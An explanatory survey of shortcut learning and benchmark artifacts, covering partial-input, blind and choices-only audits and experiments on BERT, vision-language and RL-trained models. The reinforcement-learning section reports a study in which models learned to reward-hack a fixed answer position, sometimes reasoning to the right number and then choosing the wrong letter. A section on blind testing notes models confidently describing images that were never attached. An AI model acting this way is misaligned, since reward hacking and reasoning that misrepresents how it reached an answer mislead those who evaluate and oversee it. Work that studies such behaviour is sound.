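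They then mixed the two versions in different proportions. In every mixture they followed over time, the models improved on shortcut questions much faster at first. Their later progress depended on the proportion. When 10% of the training questions were shortcut questions, the gap between shortcut and challenging questions for BiDAF, a reading model that predates BERT, peaked at 27 points and narrowed to 24. With 90%, its score on challenging questions rose initially, then stayed roughly flat for about 800 steps. Its F1 score on challenging test questions was 69 with no shortcut questions in training and 55 with 90%.

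This fits the loss argument, but the last comparison probably overstates the effect. In a training set of fixed size, raising the share of shortcut questions to 90% also cuts the number of challenging questions from about 6,300 to about 630, so some of the 14-point drop may come from training on fewer challenging questions.

### Which shortcut a model learns when several work

Real datasets usually offer more than one shortcut. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on passage questions that any of three shortcuts would answer correctly: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or picking the only name, date or other entity of the right type. They then tested the models on questions for which only one shortcut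 worked, or none did. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into a search engine, both models did best when the answer was in the first sentence. The models also did better when one of the other shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture.

In multiple choice, the researchers compared two shortcuts: choosing an option that contains a word common in correct options ("and", in the exam dataset RACE), and choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage and question. The models used word overlap first, but by the end of training they relied more on the common word. These models can compare words from the start, but they need many examples to learn that an option containing "and" is more likely to be correct.

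Shinoda and colleagues measured how easy each shortcut is to learn by making datasets in which only that shortcut worked. They trained a model on a small portion of each dataset, had it predict the answers in the next portion, and repeated this with more and more data. The total loss on these predictions, in bits, is lower when the answers are easier to learn. On Natural Questions, BERT needed 6.3 kilobits for the first-sentence shortcut and about 12 for each of the others. On SQuAD the differences were small, and RoBERTa needed fewer bits for word matching than for position.

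They also asked how many counterexamples a training set needs. They varied the share of questions on which a shortcut fails and looked for the point at which BERT did equally well on questions with and without the shortcut:

| Shortcut | Dataset | Share of counterexamples at which scores were equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer in the first sentence | SQuAD | 70% |
| Telltale word in the option | RACE | 80% |
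| Option with most word overlap | RACE | 90% |
| Sentence that best matches the question | SQuAD | a gap remained at almost every share |
| Only entity of the right type | SQuAD | a gap remained at almost every share |

Even an unbiased dataset would consist mostly of counterexamples, so these shares are not as high as they look. With four options, the one with the most overlap would be correct 25% of the time if overlap meant nothing, which makes the other 75% counterexamples. Likewise, if answers were spread evenly over a five-sentence passage, 80% would be outside the first sentence.

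Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts that are easiest to learn need the fewest counterexamples. They report that Lovering and colleagues found the opposite in earlier work on grammatical tasks. The results may conflict because equal scores on questions where a shortcut works and questions where it fails are an imperfect test of whether a model has dropped the shortcut. A passage that contains only one date, or repeats the question's wording, is easier for any reader, including one that uses no shortcut. A gap in scores could therefore remain for word and type matching even if the model no longer uses those shortcuts. Having the answer in the first sentence doesn't make a question easier in any similarly obvious way.

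### Large models that never trained on the benchmark

BERT and RoBERTa learned each dataset's regularities from its training questions. A general-purpose model that was never trained on a benchmark can't have learned regularities such as VSI-Bench's run of "2"s, unless its earlier training data included the benchmark's questions or similar ones. The older experiments therefore show what happens when someone fine-tunes a model on biased questions, but we can infer little from them about a general-purpose model's score.

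A general-purpose model can still have shortcuts it learned elsewhere. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that 15 large vision-language models, including the best available at the time, often relied on misleading associations when answering questions about images. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no examples in its prompt wrongly reported drug use in 66% of the medical notes that mentioned alcohol use and 29% of those that didn't. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the errors. After fine-tuning, a smaller Llama model made the same error in 32% and 12% of notes, respectively. Those rates are much lower, but the error was still more than twice as common in notes that mentioned alcohol use.

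Fine-tuning a large model on biased data doesn't always do much harm. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted artifacts in either 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models of three sizes. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, and two methods that train it to favor good answers over bad ones. One artifact made "no answer" the favored answer to every planted question about a passage, and raising the share of planted data from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy sharply. Another, similar to the run of "2"s, limited the answers to arithmetic problems to numbers between 1 and 5. With that artifact, the same increase lowered accuracy modestly with some methods and raised it in some cases.

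The loss argument suggests why. A model can get close to zero loss on the "no answer" examples by giving that response every time, without reading anything. The arithmetic answers included the working, so a model that had learned only that answers are small would still have a high loss on the words and numbers before the final answer. If this is right, training on worked solutions protects against a skewed answer distribution better than training on bare answers does, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

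### Reinforcement learning

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

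GRPO makes a shortcut harder to unlearn than cross-entropy does. Under cross-entropy, the questions on which the cue is wrong produce the largest gradients. Under GRPO, a model that always follows the cue gets every sampled answer right on 90% of the questions and every one wrong on the other 10%. The rewards for each question are then identical, so they produce no gradient. The model can learn from the exceptions only if it sometimes departs from the cue. If it departs from the cue and answers correctly 5% of the time, and samples eight answers per question, about a third of the exceptions ($1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$) will include a correct answer.

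Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested the extreme case in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned grade-school arithmetic problems into four-option questions, always put the correct answer at A, and trained ten models on them with GRPO. On test questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%, compared with 82% after the same training with shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models, including one with 7 billion parameters, mostly kept their accuracy, so size alone can't explain the drop in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The first stage of training also had the models answer with just a letter, which probably made the shortcut easier to learn.

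Some models still worked out the right number but then chose A. A language model judge found this in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a stricter check comparing the final number in the reasoning with the correct one found it in 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both figures were far higher than after training with shuffled options. Correct written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't using a shortcut. A further 200 steps of training with shuffled options restored some models but not others.

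A cue that is always right is rare in practice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, varied how reliable the cue was. They trained a model that could search the web or run code on a mixture of factual and mathematical questions, and attached an irrelevant formatting instruction mainly to the factual ones. They then measured how much the instruction increased pointless web searches on new math problems:

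| Share of training questions with the cue that were factual | Increase in searches (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

Each row is a single short training run, so the drop that looks like a threshold could easily have landed between 80% and 70% by accident. The cue's meaning also mattered. A label that looked like a web-index entry raised searches by as much as 39 points, while labels that looked like program code, attached to the same factual questions, raised them by at most 3.5. A large model already associates some cues with some actions before this training begins, so we can't predict whether it will pick up a cue just from how often the cue is right.

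Both experiments used planted cues. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied shortcuts that were already in a training set of 263,071 questions about videos and images. A language model answered 30.9% of the questions correctly from the text alone. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest with GRPO, its average score on three video benchmarks rose from 54.6% to 56.8%. A version trained on the full set scored 52.0%, lower than before training. The shortcut questions may not have caused that drop, however. The full-set scores match those of Video-R1, an earlier model whose training also included supervised fine-tuning, and a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 50.9%.

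## Auditing a dataset by withholding part of the input

Anyone who suspects that a dataset lets models skip the reading or looking can take away the passage or the image and see how much of a model's score survives. A *partial-input baseline* is a model that gets only part of the input, such as the question without the passage. When the missing part is an image or a video, the test is a *blind test*, and a model's score with the image in place is its *sighted* score. A full audit has five steps, roughly in order of cost:

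1. Tabulate the correct answers by question type. In a dataset built from templates, each template is a type. In other datasets, the first two or three words of the question usually work.
2. Score a program that always gives the most frequent answer for the question's type.
3. Run a capable general-purpose model on the questions without the passage or image.
4. Train a model on the partial input, then test it on questions that were not in its training data.
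5. Compare these scores with chance and with the score of a good model that gets the full input.

The table of answers is enough to reveal the run of "2"s in VSI-Bench. Running a capable model without the video will show that it can estimate the height of a refrigerator from general knowledge, which the table won't. A model trained on the partial input can pick up dataset-specific patterns too faint to spot in a table, like the many small writing habits that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier used.

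Patterns in a table can also arise by chance. Suppose a type of yes/no question has only four examples and a coin flip decided each answer. The more frequent answer will be right for 69% of them on average, only because the auditor picked it after seeing the answers. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the most frequent answer on one part of the data and scoring it on another.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure as choosing which part of the input to keep, reducing both the training and test examples to that part, then training a new model from scratch and testing it. Training a new model matters because a model that has always had an image with every question may do badly without the image just because the situation is unfamiliar. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the answers can be predicted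 from the questions alone.

It also helps to read the blind answers, not just score them. In 2026, researchers testing 3D reasoning removed the images from questions about objects made of colored blocks. All three models they tested this way answered "3" to every question about the number of visible floors, which was right 43% of the time. In a task about connected blocks of the same color, all three answered "0" every time and scored 51%. A constant answer fully accounts for these scores, so the models weren't extracting subtle clues from the wording. The researchers also deliberately made a flawed block-counting task in which the correct option was always the third of five. Without images, one model scored 100% by choosing the third option every time.

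### Reading datasets without the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, complained that many reading datasets had come out without reports of how well a model did with the question or the passage withheld. They ran those tests on five of the datasets.

*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) left the models unchanged and scrambled the data. To withhold the question, it paired each passage with a random question but kept the passage's original answer. To withhold the passage, it substituted a random one. If a model had to select its answer from the passage, the paper scattered the candidate answers through gibberish so that the model could still respond in the required format.

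The clearest failures were in bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with short template-generated stories and a 150-word vocabulary. Passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of the tasks and above 80% on four. On another task, a question-only model scored 91%, compared with 93% for the model given both the passage and the question. Some bAbI tasks use yes/no questions, where guessing would score 50%, so the scores above 80% are stronger evidence that a task can be solved without the full input.

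The other four datasets came from real text. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences from a children's book and fills in a word missing from the 21st, choosing from ten candidates. In Who-did-What, it fills in a person's name missing from the first sentence of a news article, using a second article about the same events. In CNN, it fills in a name missing from a summary point about a news story, and the dataset's builders had replaced all names with anonymous markers. The fourth is SQuAD. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for SQuAD, where they are F1 scores:

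| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

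For verbs and prepositions, the model did slightly better without the 20 sentences than with them. A person can often supply a missing preposition from the sentence around it, so this probably isn't an artifact of careless question writing. But a score on those questions still doesn't measure whether a model read the story. Even where the passage helped, most of it was sometimes unnecessary. A different model, given only the last of the 20 sentences, scored 22.8% on names and 37.9% on prepositions, compared with 22.6% and 34.1% with the full passage. On common nouns, the shorter passage lowered its score from 31.6% to 24.8%.

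These comparisons make a dataset look worse than it is when the full-input model is weak. The verb and preposition rows come from a weaker model than the rows above them. Kaushik and Lipton ran both models on names, where the weaker one scored 35.0% with full input and 29.1% with only the question. The question-only score is therefore 83% of the full-input score for the weaker model, compared with 68% for the stronger one. On one bAbI task, a passage-only model scored 60%, while the model with both inputs scored 39%. Extra information can't make a task harder for a model that uses it well, so the 39% reflects the model's weakness more than the task's difficulty.

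Kaushik and Lipton singled out CNN and SQuAD as the better-constructed datasets. They suspected that models given only the passages did well on Who-did-What by memorizing facts about particular people, which CNN prevents by replacing names with anonymous markers. But they acknowledged that earlier researchers had beaten many neural networks on CNN with a simple classifier that used eight hand-made features, such as whether a name occurs in the question.

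SQuAD's question-only score is near zero largely because the dataset's format requires a model to copy its answer from the passage, which this test withholds. Neither this test nor the passage-only test could have found some of the SQuAD shortcuts described earlier, because those shortcuts depend on both the question and the passage. For example, answering a "When" question with the only date in the passage requires the word "When" from the question and the date from the passage.

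### Training on the test set

Kaushik and Lipton trained their partial-input models on each dataset's training questions. Most benchmarks for models that take images have no training set, so Brown and colleagues trained on part of the test set instead. They call this audit, mentioned earlier, the Test-set Stress-Test.

One method divides the test questions at random into five groups, or folds. Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't process images, is trained on the questions, options and answers of four folds and then answers the questions in the fifth. After five rounds, each with a different fold held out, the model has answered every question without having trained on it. This takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions on one high-end graphics processor.

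Each question $x$ gets a bias score $s(x)$. For multiple choice, this is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it is the answer's mean relative accuracy. A high bias score means that a model can probably answer the question without the image, but it doesn't show why. So Brown and colleagues also score the same model before any training on the benchmark, which researchers call *zero-shot*, and subtract. With $s_0(x)$ for the zero-shot score and $N$ for the number of questions, the benchmark's gain is

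$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[s(x) - s_0(x)\right].$$

For example, suppose the trained model gives 85% probability to the correct height of a refrigerator. If it gave 80% before training, the difference is only 0.05, so it learned very little from the test set. If it gave 25%, the difference is 0.60, and most of its success comes from patterns in the other questions.

The table shows the results next to GPT-4o's blind accuracy on multiple-choice questions, both in percent. GPT-4o is a much larger general-purpose model from 2024. The designers of the MMStar benchmark had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image.

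| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | Qwen2-7B, trained on other folds | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

MMMU has the highest blind score for GPT-4o but the lowest gain, because the two tests measure different things. GPT-4o's 52.3% reflects what it learned before it was given the benchmark, including much of the college-level knowledge that MMMU tests and possibly some of MMMU's questions, if they were in its training data. The subtraction removes this kind of knowledge, so the gain measures only how much the answers to four fifths of the questions help with the last fifth. They help very little when the questions are spread over many academic subjects, as in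 MMMU. VSI-Bench shows the reverse pattern because its templates are repetitive. Evening out the answers would therefore help VSI-Bench but do little for MMMU, which would need questions that a well-informed reader can't answer without the picture.

Running a general-purpose model blind, without visual input, isn't enough because zero-shot scores can miss differences between benchmarks that appear after training. Qwen2-7B's blind zero-shot scores are similar on MMStar (24.2%) and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%). After training on the other folds, it gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions. Blind scores also need to be compared with chance. GPT-4o scores higher blind on CV-Bench (44.8%) than on VSI-Bench (34.0%), but random guessing gets 41.8% on CV-Bench because many of its questions have few options.

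The exact gains are uncertain because they depend on the scoring method and the model. The −0.7 for MMMU comes from averaging the probability of the correct option, while the 5.4-point rise mentioned earlier comes from counting how often the model's first choice was right. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and the scoring gave those answers credit for a random guess. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points, though part of that gain would come from learning to answer with a letter. A small gain is also only a lower limit, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

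When several questions share a picture or a room, random folds may also let the model learn something about the scene from one question and use it on another. To check this, Brown and colleagues repeated the test with all questions about a scene in the same fold. On VSI-Bench, Qwen2-7B's gain barely changed (17.0 points instead of 17.9), but a random forest's score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. They recommend reporting results for both random and scene-grouped folds.

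Anyone who builds the test with hand-made features, as Brown and colleagues did for their random forest, has to make sure that a question's own answer doesn't leak into the features. A feature can use an object's average size across the training folds, but not a value looked up using the held-out answer. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and checking that none of its features change.

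Bias scores are less reliable for single questions than on average. Brown and colleagues found that the language model and the random forest gave their highest bias scores to largely different questions, and that the rankings also varied considerably between language models. Dataset builders who remove the flagged questions can therefore expect to miss some biased questions and discard some good ones.

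### The share of a score that survives without images

Current models keep most of their accuracy on visual benchmarks when the images are removed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on six image and video benchmarks, three of them medical. They sent the usual prompts without the images and didn't mention that anything was missing. On average, the models' accuracy without images was 70 to 80% of their accuracy with them, and the figures for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%.

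This ratio overstates how much the models can do without images, because it counts lucky guesses as retained skill. If a model scores 40% blind and 50% sighted on four-option questions, the ratio is 80%. But guessing at random already gives 25%, so the model is 15 points above chance without the image and 25 points above chance with it, and the share it keeps is 60%. With $b$ for the blind score, $s$ for the sighted score and $g$ for chance, the corrected ratio is

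$$\frac{b - g}{s - g}.$$

Asadi and colleagues report enough raw counts to apply this correction to some of their results. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, and MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, has five, so chance is 25% and 20%. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Benchmark and model | Blind | Sighted | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
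| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |

The correction lowers every ratio by 11 to 20 points, but the ratios remain high. MMMU-Pro excludes the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer, yet these newer models still get nearly half of the rest right without images. Some of that accuracy may come from the answer options rather than the question. A blind test includes both, so separating their effects requires a choices-only test, which withholds the question as well as the image.

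Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but their own results include at least two exceptions. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

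They describe the medical benchmarks as the most vulnerable. One of them, VQA-RAD, has only yes/no questions in the version they used. Random guessing gets 50% on those, which would be 62.5% of a sighted score of 80%, so the question format probably explains part of that vulnerability.

Even the corrected ratio can be misleading when the sighted score is close to chance. On four-option questions, where chance is 25%, a blind score of 27% and a sighted score of 29% give a ratio of 50%, though both scores are barely above chance. It is safer to report the blind score, the sighted score and chance separately and let readers compute the ratio.

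#### Training a text-only model on chest X-ray questions

Asadi and colleagues also trained a partial-input model, using 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters. On a held-out test set, the trained model did better than the best general-purpose models, which had the X-rays, and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

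This is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions and options reveal many of the answers. The comparison with the radiologists isn't fair, because the text-only model had first trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's answers and the radiologists hadn't. But any medical model trained on ReXVQA has the same advantage, so a high test score is very weak evidence that it can read an X-ray.

#### The wording of the prompt

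A model's blind score depends on how the auditor words the prompt. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images, comparing its answers to the usual prompt with its answers to one that said the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse with that prompt in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

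They interpret this as a sign that the model works in two different ways, and that it uses hidden patterns in a benchmark only when it behaves as if the image were there. They say this is an inference. The drop could also have another cause, such as the model becoming more cautious or the extra instruction changing how it reasons, and they tested only one model. Whatever the cause, benchmark builders who use a "take a guess" prompt to find questions that don't need the image will probably miss some. Refusals can also hide such questions. Brown and colleagues counted GPT-4o's unusable blind answers, most of which were refusals, as wrong, so its blind score of 52.3% on MMMU may be too low.

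When Asadi and colleagues named the benchmark in the prompt, Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy rose on both benchmarks where they tried this. This suggests the model had learned something about those benchmarks in training. The increase is another reason to try several prompts and report the highest score.

An auditor should also confirm that the images reach the model in the sighted test. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images without attaching any, the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average. One reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342". If a fault in the test software drops the images, the answers may not reveal it, and the auditor will record a blind score as a sighted one.

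### A benchmark that passes

For comparison, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that the best model they tested solved few tasks without the visual input. Their benchmark has 522 tasks about things that a photograph or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Models answer in their own words, and another model checks each answer against criteria that people wrote. People solved 93.1% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models tested, solved 53.6% with the photographs and videos and 6.6% without them.

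The model attempted each of the 522 tasks three times and solved only four of them on all three attempts. Its average score of 6.6% comes to about 103 correct answers, 12 of which came from those four tasks. The other 91 or so came from tasks that it solved once or twice, so it solved roughly 50 to 95 tasks at least once.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model was guessing, and note that its successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers. The results are consistent with guessing. Random guesses on about 69 two-way questions, tried three times each, would produce the 103 correct answers observed, and about nine of those questions would be answered correctly all three times. The model did this on four. A model that knew the answers, or had a reliable shortcut to them, would have repeated its successes much more often.

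The blind scores are low partly because the questions are open-ended. With four options per question, random guessing would have scored 25%, and the auditor would have had to look for small differences above that. GPT-6 Astra's blind score was 2.4% on photographs and 11.7% on videos, so a further check would be most useful for the video questions.

Guo and colleagues didn't train a model on the questions, so their result covers only what a general-purpose model can do without preparation. VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions also looked fairly safe from shortcuts, with a zero-shot score of 25.5%, until training on the other folds raised the score to 39.1%. A similar rise seems less likely with 522 varied questions written by people, but nobody has reported testing this.

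### A sighted model may still use the image

A high score from a blind model doesn't show that models given the image fail to use it. The simple model trained on VQA could often answer "What sport" questions from the wording alone, yet its accuracy more than doubled when it also had the photograph.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tests whether models given the full input ignore the context in natural language inference, where hypothesis-only classifiers do well. The researchers edited the context, which a hypothesis-only model never gets, to produce examples that such a model was bound to get wrong. Models with the full input got most of these examples right, so they were often using the context to overcome the dataset's artifacts. The paper calls high partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs", meaning that they show a model might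 be ignoring the context but can't prove that it is.

An auditor can't determine from a blind score whether a sighted model that answers "2" counted or guessed. To find out, the auditor has to test that model on out-of-distribution inputs for which counting and guessing give different answers.

A question can also come with the evidence needed to answer it and still be answerable without that evidence. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, give the example of a question about the color of a sidewalk. The photograph shows the color, but the question and options favor "gray" even without it. To find out which inputs questions require, they had people label 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks by whether they could be answered from the image alone, from the text alone, from either one, or only from both together.

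Such labels are expensive, so researchers more often infer the same thing by running a set of models with the image, the text, both or neither. The researchers warn that the result then depends on which models are in the set. For example, if none of the models can read graphs well, they will fail a question about a graph even with both inputs, and their failure won't show which inputs the question requires.

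### Shortcuts that need both inputs

A low partial-input score doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts either. Feng and colleagues built datasets that pass a partial-input test even though they contain a trivial shortcut. They made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label (entailment, neutral or contradiction), and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model then gets three identical inputs with three different answers and can't beat chance, while a model with the full input can read the answer from the premise.

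A premise-only model would catch that trick, so Feng and colleagues built a second version that defeats both tests. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the pair determined the label:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
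| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If a model sees only that the premise contains A, or only that the hypothesis contains B, all three labels are therefore equally likely. A model that sees both words can look up the answer without understanding either sentence.

Nobody adds code words to a real dataset, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a natural example. They trained BERT on SNLI three times. It scored 88.3% with the full input and 70.1% with only the hypothesis. Adding one word to the hypothesis, the last noun of the premise, raised the score to 74.6%. The extra 4.5 points equal 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

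One of those examples has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise whose last noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered entailment, but the model that was also given "camera" correctly answered contradiction. The extra word helped because in several training examples, a child in the premise smiles at a camera and the hypothesis claims that the child is crying.

Feng and colleagues call the pattern an artifact because the extra word would be useless to a person. This is slightly too strong, since people tend to smile for cameras and a person who had to guess might use that. But "camera" doesn't contradict "crying", and a model that treats it as a contradiction hasn't compared the two sentences. The gain is also small next to the 18-point gap between the hypothesis-only and full-input scores, so the experiment shows that such patterns exist in SNLI, but not that they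 explain much of what full-input models do.

In question answering, shortcuts that combine the inputs are probably more common, because matching words between the question and the passage is an easy rule to learn. An auditor can extend the partial-input test to look for them by restoring a small piece of the withheld input. To test for the "only date in the passage" shortcut, for example, one could reduce each question to its first word and keep the passage. If a model still finds the answer from "When" and the passage, the rest of the question wasn't needed. Each test checks for one suspected pattern, and, as Feng and colleagues point out, nobody can list all the patterns a model might find.

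## Multiple-choice questions answered from the options alone

The options in a multiple-choice question can contain enough clues to identify the correct answer. An auditor can check for such clues with a choices-only test, which gives the model only the options.

### How options give the answer away

Here is an invented item from a test about baking:

> What makes bread dough rise before it goes into the oven?
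>
> A. The salt melts
> B. Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps
> C. The flour evaporate
> D. The water freezes

B still stands out with the question covered. It is by far the longest option, because a correct answer often needs extra detail to be accurate. C has a grammatical error, which suggests that its writer took less care over it. An ingredient changes state in each of the three wrong options, which makes B the odd one out. The wrong options are also absurd as descriptions of anything that happens in a warm kitchen. Yeast, flour, salt and water suggest bread, so someone who has baked could guess the question and then answer it.

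The writer can remove the length and grammar cues by shortening B to "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide" and rewording the others to match, as in "Salt gives off carbon dioxide". But only one of the new options is true, so anyone who knows a little about yeast can still pick it. The bare words "yeast", "salt", "flour" and "water" are safer, since none of them is true or false by itself. The same four options could also follow a question about which ingredient supplies the gluten, with flour as the answer. Yeast may still stand out, though, because it is the only living thing on the list.

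Real benchmark questions have the same cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give examples from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with ten options each. In a question about what bacterial cells lack, the correct option lists six cell components and no other option lists more than three. In a question about a change in entropy, nine options end in the unit J/K and the correct one is 0 with no unit.

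These cues are especially common in HellaSwag, the dataset with machine-written wrong options, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 validation items. It found language errors in the wrong options of 68.6% of the items and in the correct option of 24.1%. The gap per option is smaller, because each item has three wrong options. If errors occurred independently, a rate of about 32% per wrong option would produce the 68.6% figure. Implausible content is probably the stronger cue. Gemini found it in the wrong options of 85.1% of the items. One of these options recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

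Options that contain little information reveal little about the correct answer. Winogrande items have two single-word options, and Chizhov and colleagues found that a model without the question text scored 49.8%, no better than chance. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, also got a chance-level result on LEXam, a set of law exams with options like "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question.

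### Prompting and fine-tuning

An auditor can run a choices-only test by prompting an existing model. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open models a few examples containing only the options and the correct letter, then had them answer new items from the options alone. They used HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and ARC (grade-school science). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model clearly beat a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. LLaMA-2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

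The auditor can also fine-tune a model to pick the correct option from the options alone, as Chandak and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on a random half of the test items and tested on the other half. The last column of the table adjusts for the number of options by giving each score's gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain. All figures are percentages.

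| Benchmark | Chance | Options only, fine-tuned | Share of distance to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |

MMLU-Pro is an extension of MMLU for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options. The raw scores on the two are nearly equal, but the adjusted score is much higher for MMLU-Pro, which suggests that the machine-written options are easier to recognize. Language models also wrote some of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

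The model reached 51% on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro without the question or the image. The blind scores reported earlier came from the four-option version. The 51% may be somewhat too high because Chandak and colleagues combined two subsets that present largely the same questions, once as text and once as screenshots. If the random split put one copy of a question in the training half and the other in the test half, the model could have remembered the answer.

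As with blind tests, datasets can rank differently under prompting than under fine-tuning, because only a fine-tuned model can learn patterns specific to one dataset. Given only the options on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 23% with prompting and 41% after fine-tuning.

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag from which Chizhov and colleagues filtered out many flawed items. When given only the options, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but fine-tuned models do better, scoring 93% compared with 87%. The filtering evidently removed cues that prompted models use and left others that models can learn through fine-tuning. Chandak and colleagues don't explain why the fine-tuned score rose, but a change in the mix of sources may be one reason. HellaSwag's texts come from video captions and WikiHow's how-to articles, and Chizhov and colleagues note that removing flawed items would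 remove most of the captions. Gemini flagged implausible wrong options in 93.3% of the WikiHow items but only 67.8% of the caption items, so the remaining items may be easier for a trained classifier.

The fine-tuned score is more relevant to someone who plans to train on a dataset, because their model could also learn those habits. Someone comparing general-purpose models learns more from prompting several strong ones.

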